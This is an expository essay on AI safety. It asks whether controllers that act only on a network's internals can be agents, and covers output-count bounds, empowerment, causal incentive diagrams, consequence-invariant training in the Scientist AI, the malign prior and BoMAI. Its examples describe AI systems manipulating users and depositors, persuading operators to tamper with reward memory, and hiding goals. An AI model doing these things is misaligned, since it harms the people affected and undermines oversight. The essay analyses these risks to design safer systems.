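Whether a machine counts as an agent often depends on whether we include the process that created it. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, whereas the training process that produced it is. In their view, simple agents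 often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

An engineer could apply the test to the Explainer by training it twice. In the second run, doctors respond differently to the system's answers, perhaps by treating only when the probability of success is above 0.8. If the training score comes from a fixed set of old records, both runs produce the same Explainer, apart from chance differences, so the training process is not an agent with respect to patients. If the score depends on how patients fare after each answer, the two Explainers may differ, and the process may well be an agent with respect to patients. In both cases, changing how the Predictor responds to the Explainer's suggestions would change what the Explainer learns, so the process is an agent with respect to the computation.

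This result is more useful than a simple yes or no, but it has limits. The creation process can also include the developers. If they notice that doctors misuse the answers and redesign the training to compensate, the Explainer and its developers together adapt to the world, even when every score comes from old records. And an Explainer that could learn while in use might pass the test without any retraining.

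Testing components separately can also give the wrong answer. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to pick an action. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. The critic's aim is to make its estimates match the reward, so someone analyzing that diagram would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward, even though in any practical sense it is. A controller and its base network are also two trained components with different tasks, so examining each alone could miss an aim they have together.

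The adaptation test does not settle premise 2 by itself. A controller with no effects on the world might adapt if it were given a way to act on it, as the controller with the new email account did. Whether it counts as an agent depends on which changes the experimenter may make. If the experimenter may give it new outputs, it can be an agent even while it has no means of affecting the world.

### Bounds on reach, motive and skill

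If agency comes in degrees, a restriction can be useful without eliminating agency. A restriction could limit the controller's reach (what it can affect), its motive (what it is disposed to seek) or its skill (how well it plans). These correspond roughly to affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Restricting a controller to internal actions limits its reach, provided the effects of those actions stay internal. It does not directly limit the controller's motives or skill. Like the argument from lack of means, the restriction has the major advantage of holding regardless of what training produced. However, it depends on the controller's surroundings as much as on the controller itself, so it stops holding if someone connects the controller to something outside.

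A bound on motive doesn't depend on which actions the controller is permitted to take. If a controller has no preferences about the world, it will still have none after an engineer gives it an email account, at least until further training. But nobody can confirm this just by reading a list of permitted commands. Bengio and colleagues suggest bounding skill by restricting an AI's knowledge to one field or limiting it to short plans, and either could reduce the danger. However, a controller's job is to plan computations well, so its developers will keep trying to increase its skill.

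Bengio and colleagues limit both the Scientist AI's affordances and its goal-directedness because they think safety measures should be redundant. It is worth calculating how much safety limiting affordances would provide if the other measures failed.

### How far a choice among N outputs can reach

Suppose the controller can affect the world only by selecting one of $N$ outputs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that some event happens if the system gives output $i$. If a random device picked the output instead, with every output equally likely, the event would happen with probability

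$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

Probabilities are never negative, so the largest $p_i$ cannot be greater than the sum of all of them, which is $N\bar p$. Therefore

$$\max_i p_i \le N\bar p.$$

However clever it is, the controller can make the event at most $N$ times as likely as random choice would.

In the earlier drug example, the doctor gives the drug if the Explainer mentions the randomisation and withholds it if the Explainer mentions the unpublished trial. If the Explainer chose between the two by tossing a coin, the patient would get the drug half the time. An Explainer that aims to get the patient treated can always mention the randomisation, which makes treatment certain and so doubles its probability.

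Now suppose the controller selects an output in each of $T$ rounds and can adapt its later choices to what happened after earlier ones. In any round, a random device has a $1/N$ chance of picking the output that the controller's strategy would have picked. It therefore matches the strategy in every round with probability $1/N^T$, and when it does, the event is exactly as likely as it would be under the strategy. It follows that

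$$P_{\text{strategy}}(\text{event}) \le N^T \, P_{\text{random}}(\text{event}).$$

The limit weakens quickly as answers accumulate. The table shows the highest probability the limit allows for an event that would have a one-in-a-million chance if the answers were random.

| Number of answers | Each answer is yes or no | Each answer is a whole percentage from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
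| 2 | 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 98 |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | no limit |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | no limit |
| 20 | no limit | no limit |

Ten yes/no answers multiply the chance by at most 1,024. For twenty, the limit is 1,048,576, which would take the probability above one, so the bound no longer rules anything out. No tighter general bound is possible without further assumptions. If a lock opens only after one series of 20 yes/no answers, random answers open it about once in a million attempts, but a controller that knows the code opens it every time.

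Bengio and colleagues give a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, as an example of zero affordances. But many people with the condition can still blink. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye, even though each blink carried very little information.

The number $N$ counts the different outputs that can leave the system, not the options inside it. An Explainer might choose among a billion statements, but if the system outputs only a whole percentage from 0 to 100, $N$ is 101. The count has to include everything that leaves the system, even differences in when the answer arrives. The bound covers the worst case, in which a controller can produce any output and predict exactly how people will respond. The Explainer can only affect the output through a Predictor, which may not produce the output the Explainer is aiming for.

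Because the controller is supposed to be accurate, a designer may prefer to compare it with a trusted system that gives output $i$ with probability $\rho_i$, rather than with random answers. The same reasoning then shows that always giving output $i$ makes an event at most $1/\rho_i$ times as likely as it would be under the trusted system. If the trusted system would answer "unsafe" in one case in a hundred, a controller that always did so could make some event up to a hundred times as likely. Rare answers therefore deserve the most scrutiny, even when there are only two possible answers.

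### Empowerment, and why a few bits can matter

The bound is simpler to state in bits. A choice among $N$ outputs carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and each bit can at most double the probability of an event. But the bound counts all $N$ outputs, even though many may have the same effect or none.

Empowerment is a measure that takes this into account. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, or roughly the largest number of bits that the agent could send to its own future senses by acting. Write $A$ for the action and $S$ for what the agent observes afterwards. Then

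$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{P(A)} I(A;S),$$

where $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the action, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment can never exceed $\log_2 N$, and noise usually makes it smaller. On ice that never made it slip, the mouse would have one bit of empowerment over its position. With a one-in-four chance of slipping, it has only about 0.19 bits.

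Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to distinguish simulated agents with zero, intermediate and high agency. The agents move through a T-shaped maze, where they can go left, go right or first visit a cue, and may find cheese or a shock. The researchers vary agency by altering each agent's internal model of the maze. They argue that as agents get better at seeking information, effective control has to shift from external constraints to the agents' preferences, or, in the terms used here, from bounding reach to bounding motive.

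When empowerment is used to bound a system's reach, however, it matters whose model is used to calculate it. Wilson and colleagues measure capacity between actions and anticipated observations, and a system can anticipate effects that it doesn't have. An observer who interprets the sealed box as switching a lamp that the box can see would calculate one bit of empowerment, although the box actually has none. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a controller whose model leaves out the doctor would appear to have no empowerment over patients even if its choices were deciding who gets treated.

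Empowerment is also an average, so it can be small even when the stakes are high. Suppose one of two possible answers leads to a disaster one time in a thousand and the other never does. The capacity of the channel from the answer to whether the disaster happens is about 0.0005 bits, but most people would still want to know which answer the controller favours.

The factor-of-$N$ bound has a similar weakness, because it limits how much the controller can increase a risk but not the risk itself. The derivation also works if $p_i$ stands for the expected harm from output $i$ instead of a probability. The controller can then cause at most $N$ times the harm that random answers would cause, which is reassuring only if random answers would cause very little. Suppose a regulator asks the system whether to approve a dangerous drug for ten million people. The answer is a single bit, so $N = 2$. A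 coin toss would approve the drug half the time, and the bound allows a controller to make approval certain. A designer can judge whether the bound is useful by asking whether a random answer would be acceptable, which it would not be for a drug that ten million people will take.

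## When the reward depends on events outside the machine

If a single yes-or-no answer can decide whether ten million people take a dangerous drug, it matters which answer a controller's training favours. According to premise 4, nothing in that training favours effects on the world. Whether this is true depends on how the designers calculate the reward, and we can't learn that from a list of the controller's permitted actions.

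### Causal paths from a choice to a score

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's choices can affect its reward. It contains the system's decisions, its rewards and any other relevant variables, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to identify the variables a system could gain by influencing.

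One example is a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Its choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects clicks indirectly, because posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on next. The designers want only the direct effect. But an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the program could earn more by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

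To define the incentive, write $D$ for the decision, $X$ for some other variable and $U$ for the reward. Suppose the system follows its best policy, except that $X$ takes the value it would have had under a different decision $d$. Call that value $X_d$. The system has an incentive to influence $X$ if, for some $d$, this substitution changes the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

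Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling $X$ is a means of getting reward. They prove that some choice of numbers for a diagram produces this incentive exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. A particular system with such a path may still lack the incentive. The theorem covers a single decision, but we can apply it to a controller by treating the selection of its whole policy as that decision.

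The criterion excludes side effects. If every good policy happens to change users' opinions, but opinions have no effect on the reward, there is no incentive to change them. It also excludes variables that the system would benefit from controlling but can't. The recommender might do better if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it can't change those initial opinions. An earlier version of the framework was less strict about this, and Carey, Langlois and colleagues concluded in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) that it overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

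A diagram is only as accurate as the causal knowledge behind it, and it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. But designers usually know where the controller's reward comes from, so for premise 4 they can often draw the most important arrows with confidence.

### Four rewards for the same controller

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different ways of training a system can produce different diagrams. Suppose a controller chooses which analysis the base network carries out, and the base network then gives an answer. The designers could reward the controller in at least four ways.

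| Reward | Path from the controller's choice to the score | What lies on the path outside the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed data | choice → answer → score | nothing |
| Another network's score | choice → answer → judging network → score | nothing, while the judging network stays fixed |
| Users' approval | choice → answer → users' beliefs → rating | users' beliefs |
| Later real outcomes | choice → answer → people's actions → events → score | people's actions and the events that follow |

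With fixed data, the recorded outcome also affects the score, but the controller's choice does not affect the record. Premise 4 is therefore true of the reward itself, although a controller could still acquire an aim by accident.

Rewarding the controller for users' approval gives it an incentive to be convincing, which matches an incentive to be correct only if users can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. If the reward depends on later outcomes, the controller's answer affects the score through everything that happens in between, including the doctor's decision and the patient's health.

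A score from another network is harder to classify. To fix the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for real clicks. The program would then gain nothing by changing users' opinions, as long as the model predicts what users would click on if their opinions hadn't been changed. If the predictions include the effect of earlier posts on users' opinions, the score would again reward manipulation.

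The same problem could affect any judging network that estimates consequences. Training would favour answers that the judge predicts will change people's behaviour in the rewarded direction, and those answers may well change it once someone publishes them. Under the path criterion, the system still has no incentive to influence real people, because no real person lies between its choice and its score. Designers therefore have to check what the judge predicts as well as the arrows in the causal diagram. They also have to check whether anyone updates the judge using reactions to the system's answers, since that would put users back on the path.

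### A forecast that helps to break a bank

Suppose a controller can choose between two analyses. Analysis A leads the system to forecast that a bank will fail, and analysis B leads it to forecast that the bank will survive. The system publishes its forecast and depositors respond. If it forecasts failure, many withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. If it forecasts survival, the bank survives with probability 0.8. The controller receives a reward of 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 otherwise.

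If the designers grade forecasts on what happens, A earns 0.9 on average and B earns 0.8. Training then favours A, the analysis that helps cause the bank to fail. Over a thousand such banks, always picking A instead of B produces 100 more correct forecasts but raises the number of failures from 200 to 900.

If the designers instead grade the same controller on archived cases in which nobody published a forecast and 10% of the banks failed, A earns 0.1 and B earns 0.9, so training favours B. The controller still has the same two actions, and each leads to the same forecast as before, so the two setups differ only in the source of the grade.

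We can check this against the definition. When forecasts are graded on actual outcomes, the best policy is A, with an expected score of 0.9. If we keep the forecast of failure but give the bank the outcome it would have had after a forecast of survival, it fails with probability 0.2. The expected score falls to 0.2, so there is an incentive to influence the bank. With archived cases, the best policy is B. The recorded outcome is the same whichever analysis the controller picks, so the substitution changes nothing and there is no such incentive.

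Training on the archive removes the incentive to choose a forecast for its effect on depositors, but publishing the forecast still affects them. A controller trained this way picks B, and the bank then fails with probability 0.2, twice the archived rate.

The example also shows why it matters that the diagram doesn't show how strong each path is. Suppose the designers grade a share $w$ of the training cases on outcomes and the rest on the archive, and the controller can't tell which is which. A earns $0.1 + 0.8w$ and B earns $0.9 - 0.1w$, so training favours A only if $w$ is greater than 8/9, even though the path from the forecast through the bank to the score exists for any $w$ above zero. With these numbers, grading a small share of cases on outcomes does little harm, but it might do much more with a rarer kind of forecast or a stronger reaction from depositors.

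The controller doesn't need to understand bank runs for this to happen. The training procedure samples both analyses and makes A more likely because it scores higher. Researchers have to run experiments to determine whether the resulting controller represents the bank's failure as something to bring about or has only learned that A scores higher.

### Training without feedback from consequences

The 2026 paper on the Scientist AI turns this distinction into a requirement. Bengio and colleagues ask for consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the procedure rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, so the training can't score a Predictor using the effects that the judging network estimates.

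The requirement applies to the score, the rule that adjusts the network, and the choice among saved versions of the network (checkpoints), which is easy to overlook. A developer could train ten forecasters entirely on the archive, publish forecasts from each for a month and keep the most accurate one. Training would not have rewarded any of them for what happened after publication, but the selection would favour a forecaster whose forecasts cause banks to fail.

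The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences. It can estimate what would happen to a particular bank if we published a forecast of its failure, and training can penalise it for departing from the best estimate that the fixed data support. The guardrail may act on such estimates because its criteria are explicit and people can audit them.

Developers may also add records of what happens after deployment to the data for a later training run. This avoids rewarding the current Predictor for its effects, but the data must include any forecasts that were published. If an earlier system published forecasts of failure and someone archived the resulting failures without noting the forecasts, the next run's data would show banks failing 90% of the time and training would favour A, even though every run used fixed data. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat published predictions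 as interventions, meaning actions that change later events, which should keep a forecast's effect separate from the evidence about the bank.

The formal definition is based on symmetry. Imagine a list of all possible worlds, each with a prior probability, which is its probability before anyone looks at the data. A consequence shuffle, written $\sigma$, exchanges worlds in such a way that the past stays the same and every event keeps its prior probability. For example, it might turn heads into tails in every future coin toss. A Predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if its answers do not change when we relabel the question in the same way:

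$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) \quad \text{for every shuffle } \sigma.$$

A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives $Q$ and the relabelled Predictor $\sigma Q$ the same score. For the training process, write $Q \to Q'$ for an update that turns the Predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. Relabelling both of them must leave the probability of the update unchanged:

$$P(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = P(Q \to Q').$$

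Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the objective and the training process, but not on every Predictor produced during training, because an untrained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

Suppose two banks, North and South, have the same history and the same prospects, and a designer rewards the system whenever North fails. Swapping the two banks' futures leaves every prior probability unchanged but changes the score, so the objective is not consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that the formal condition excludes objectives that reward a Predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes. They label this a claim with a supporting argument, not a theorem, and leave the exact relationship between the formal and informal requirements to future work. They do prove that the ideal target of training is consequence-invariant. This target is the Bayesian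 posterior, the set of probabilities obtained by updating the prior on the fixed data.

Another example shows how much the condition can rule out. A counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the counter will move up, the counter moves up with that probability, so any prediction in that range is accurate. A Predictor that aimed to bring the counter to 5 could publish 3/4 whenever the counter was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this. Exchanging up and down is a valid shuffle here, so if the Predictor pushes the counter up at 3, it has to push it down by the same amount at −3.

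The Predictor could still steer the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and remove it in a variant where the counter runs around a circle from a random starting point. The protection depends on having enough symmetries, which they call a critical caveat that the paper does not analyse. This caveat seems important for the bank, because failure and survival have very different prior probabilities and no shuffle simply swaps them. The definition therefore constrains forecasts about a single bank less directly than it constrains the counter.

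### Whether the requirement covers the Explainer

All of this concerns the Predictor, but the Scientist AI's controller is the Explainer. In the 2026 paper, the Explainer operates during training as well as afterwards, because its proposals determine which unobserved statements the Predictor learns about. When the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals.

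Bengio and colleagues do not give the Explainer its own training objective, but they use $Q$ to mean the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's proposals. The requirement therefore seems to cover the Explainer as part of the process that produces $Q$. Training the Explainer on real outcomes would select full predictions for their consequences, which the requirement forbids.

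That reading leaves two gaps, the first of which is practical. A developer could satisfy every condition for the core network and then train the Explainer separately on whether published forecasts came true. The core network would have learned only from the archive, but the Explainer would still learn to pick analysis A if the network's forecast depended on which analysis it had considered. An explicit rule for the Explainer would prevent this mistake. The paper comes closest to one in an appendix, which recommends judging any learned component that selects tool calls by whether it improves the Predictor's training objective, not by whether it achieves downstream effects. The same rule would suit the Explainer.

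The other gap is in the formal model, which defines a Predictor as a function from questions to probabilities. This leaves out the Explainer's proposed statements, which the real system can also show to users. The model therefore treats two Explainers that lead to the same probabilities as the same Predictor, even if one shows the doctor a frightening argument and the other a dull one. If users' reactions to those arguments affected the Explainer's score, the definition of $Q$ would not capture the resulting incentive.

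The Explainer also lacks the single correct answer that limits the Predictor's freedom. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 proposal that even the Predictor can lose it when a question assumes something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, which becomes zero divided by zero if the assumption has probability zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a hidden goal could influence which one the Predictor gives. They prevent this by keeping questions consistent, but the Explainer can still have several equally good statements to propose for a consistent question.

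### The safety bound

Even if no reward depends on consequences, a network could end up with a dangerous pattern of answers by accident. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability of this.

The theorem considers a specific harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail multiplies the odds of that event by more than a set factor, compared with a system that never answers. They then group Predictors into bands by loss, a number that measures how far a Predictor is from the training target. Two quantities matter:

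- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it can't exceed that bound either.

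The hard part is showing that the two quantities are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They use consequence-invariance to support the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$, not directly in the theorem. If no training signal depends on consequences, there is no direct pressure for training to concentrate on dangerous Predictors. That pressure exists for the outcome-graded forecaster, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be enormous.

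They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and it must misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made a similar argument in a talk, saying that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

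The number is so small because the calculation treats mistakes as independent, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. Mistakes made by one network often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million had a general tendency to underestimate psychological harm, and that tendency caused all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in a technical appendix, noting that the sparsity can collapse if harmful deviations line up with changes that barely affect the loss. They also say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not establish the claim.

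The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the posterior will not reflect it, and a Predictor that also fails to reflect it will not count as dangerous. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, agents built around the Predictor or interactions among several Predictors.

The guardrail checks one answer at a time. If it permits any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by less than 1.01, and the effects compound, a thousand answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that even with a perfect Predictor, the whole series of permitted answers stays within the safety limit. For readers who doubt the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$, they offer a simpler result that with enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and deploying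 it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. But this result does not protect against a Predictor that is dangerous partway through training.

They also address the worry that training to reduce prediction errors would teach a network to make the world more predictable. They answer that the errors come from a fixed dataset, so changing the world doesn't reduce them. This answer applies the path criterion again, and it is convincing for a single training run. They are more tentative about whether a network's answers reflect everything it knows. They note that the Explainer's statements make some of the reasoning visible and that inconsistent arguments raise the loss, but they accept that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in language.

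### Goals that enter through the prior

Another objection does not depend on the reward. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that hypotheses with goals of their own could enter a predictor through its prior. He made the argument about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later explained the argument at length.

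The idea is roughly that a short program could describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone is using programs like the one describing their universe to make predictions. They could then predict the observed data correctly until the predictor gave their program enough weight, and give a false prediction when it would serve their purposes. The predictor would have acquired a goal-driven component because that component explained the data well, even though its designers trained it only on fixed data.

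In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think this unlikely. Adding a goal to a theory makes the theory longer, and every extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A goal-driven theory would also use limited computing power for planning, making its predictions less accurate elsewhere. They add that more research is needed.

The calculation works if the goal-driven theory is the honest theory with extra instructions attached. Christiano's hypothesis instead starts from another description of the world, which might be shorter than the whole honest theory. A theory can also overcome a fixed penalty by predicting better. If it assigned twice the honest theory's probability to each of ten observations, it would recover the whole factor of 1,024. The second reason seems stronger for real systems, which have little computing to spare, than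 for the idealised prior, which has no computing limit.

Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 paper that a posterior can contain a hypothesis that models a malicious agent without the posterior itself being one. If that hypothesis became dominant, they expect that users could discover it by asking for explanations, and that estimates of harm would rise until the guardrail withheld answers. This works if the hypothesis represents the agent's plans accurately. It's less clear that it would work if the hypothesis produced deliberately false predictions, since the guardrail's estimates of harm come from the same posterior.

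Researchers still disagree about whether the original argument succeeds. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant doubts that the imagined beings could understand a prior well enough to manipulate it if they lacked the computing power to use it themselves. Another replies that such gaps between understanding and computing power are common.

For a controller, the worry is somewhat indirect. The Explainer's proposals could affect whether a goal-driven explanation receives any attention. Training the Explainer on fixed data would not prevent this, because the explanation would gain influence by fitting those data.

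### An agent in a sealed room

A designer can keep outside events out of the reward without fixed data. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that learns from rewards as it acts but receives each reward before its actions can affect the outside world.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, and all of that reward is fixed before the operator can act outside the room. The diagram therefore has a path from BoMAI's actions to the outside world, but no path from there back to the current episode's reward.

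In the bank example, the operator would grade the analysis before anyone published the forecast. The depositors would react too late to affect the grade, so A would no longer gain from breaking the bank. However, A's analysis could still affect its grade by influencing what the operator believes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness is rewarded only as far as the operator can recognise it. They think people could find and fix such failures by trial and error, provided the agent has no goals outside the room.

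They also warn that an agent may behave unsafely even when the diagram looks safe, because it acts on its own model of the world. Suppose BoMAI believes that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It might then try to persuade the operator to start an outside process that later changes the stored number. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well.

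Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless belief by giving less prior weight to models that use more memory during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs extra memory if it makes the current reward depend on outside events that the agent influences. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, provided the true description of the world is among those it considers.

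The evidence for the memory assumption is modest. In a public collection of reinforcement learning tasks, Cohen and colleagues found that among agents with above-median performance, those in larger environments used more memory. The theorem concerns BoMAI's behavior in the long run, and they give only informal arguments about its behavior before then. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, since it has to consider models of the entire world.

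A designer could borrow BoMAI's principle by rewarding a controller as soon as the base network answers and never revising the reward, but the algorithm is harder to borrow. BoMAI plans each episode separately by explicit calculation, so it can't give up reward now to earn more in a later episode. Developers would lose that protection if they trained several controllers and kept the one with the highest average reward over many episodes. If a controller's early forecasts caused a few banks to fail, operators might become more willing to believe pessimistic analyses, and the controller's later grades could then give it the highest average.

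## What trained controllers have learned to do

An incentive to influence belongs to a training setup, whereas a disposition belongs to the system that training produces. One does not guarantee the other. In the bank example, grading forecasts on real events gives the controller an incentive to pick analysis A, but training can reinforce only the choices that the controller actually tries. Suppose a single adjustable number sets the probability $p$ of picking A, through the usual S-shaped function. Training then raises that number at an average rate proportional to

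$$(0.9 - 0.8)\,p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.025. At $p = 0.001$ it is about 250 times smaller, so the developers may well finish training before the controller has learned to prefer A, even though the incentive is equally strong in both cases.

Even a controller that does learn to pick A need not care about its score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a policy without having to become its aim. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. In their simplest form, these methods change the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ after each action by

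$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The reward multiplies the update, but the network need never receive it as an input. A high reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, which could be a habit, a rule of thumb or a plan for reaching some other goal.

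Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would take the reward and leave the pizza. A controller that has only learned "pick A when depositors are nervous" causes banks to fail, but it is not a reward optimiser.

Whether a controller picks A out of habit or to make the bank fail matters once circumstances change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Both habits led to the coin during training, so nobody could have told from the agent's score which one it had learned. Nobody could tell from a controller's score why it picks A, either.

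*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies incentives that training leaves unused. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes its own future inputs, as a recommender does when the posts it shows change its users. The paper's basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between a learner's present and future selves. If defecting earns one point now but loses two at the next step, a learner that considers only its immediate reward will always defect and average −1 per step, although it would average 0 by always cooperating.

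Learners trained only on immediate reward may not act on the incentive to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, an outer training process that compares whole learners and adjusts how they learn. Some learners began to cooperate, even though their own training still counted only immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard method with no outer process, also failed the test in some runs. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their scores by changing the population of users.

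Cooperating is undesirable here because it means that the learner exploits its effect on its own future inputs. Krueger and colleagues prevented this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner did not collect the benefits of its own earlier actions. Their learners were very simple, and choosing between two options is far simpler than planning. But the experiment supports the earlier worry about developers who keep the best of several trained controllers.

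### A controller that steers another network from inside

An experiment from Google comes much closer to the kind of controller at issue. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built a "metacontroller" that can only alter the internal activations of another network, and trained it by reward to get a simulated body to a series of places.

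The experiment used two simulated worlds. In the first, an agent moves one square at a time on a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant walks across a smaller grid, and the network sets the turning force at each of the robot's eight joints. A task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt.

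Kobayashi and colleagues first trained the base network to predict what expert agents would do next, using recordings of their behaviour. The recordings contained no rewards or labels for where an expert was heading, but the network still learned to track where the expert was heading. In the grid world, a simple linear classifier applied to the network's activations could identify the expert's current subgoal about 50% of the time from the middle layers onward, compared with about 30% in earlier layers.

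They then froze the base network, so that its own settings no longer changed, and attached the metacontroller halfway through it. At each moment, the following happens:

1. The metacontroller reads $e_t$, the list of activations that the base network passes from one layer to the next.
2. An encoder proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$, which consists of eight numbers.
3. A switching unit produces a value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how far the new code replaces the old one: $z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}$.
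4. A decoder turns the code into a matrix $U_t$, and the base network continues its calculation with $e_t + U_t e_t$ in place of $e_t$.

The same code steers the base network for many steps if $\beta_t$ stays near 0, and a new code replaces it if $\beta_t$ jumps to 1.

In its first stage of training, the metacontroller learned to steer the base network toward better predictions of the recorded experts' moves, using a loss computed from fixed data. The encoder received the whole recording, including what the expert did later, but the loss penalized how much information it passed on. With this penalty, the switching unit learned to stay near 0 and jump toward 1 when the expert changed destination, even though it was given no labels for those changes.

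The codes came to stand for destinations. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them partway through other attempts. Inserting a "go to blue" code raised the share of attempts that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that the ant had never visited in immediate succession during training, inserting the right code raised success from 10% to 24%. These gains are modest, but the codes came from different layouts and the method of collecting them was noisy.

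In the second stage, a new policy took over choosing the codes, using only past information. It received a reward of 1 if the body in the simulated world visited every colour in the right order and 0 otherwise. The base network, the decoder and the switching unit stayed fixed and formed part of the policy's environment. The policy chose a new code only when the switching unit triggered a change.

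The test task in the grid world required twelve visits, whereas the training recordings contained six. None of its transitions from one familiar pair of colours to the next appeared in the recordings. When the base network generated moves by itself, it succeeded about once in a million attempts. The table compares the methods that Kobayashi and colleagues tried.

| Method | How it searches | Result on the new tasks |
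|---|---|---|
| Metacontroller with switching | tries codes that each last many steps | high success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | tries individual moves by the base network | no learning within a million attempts |
| Metacontroller without switching | tries a new code at every step | some early successes, but no improvement |
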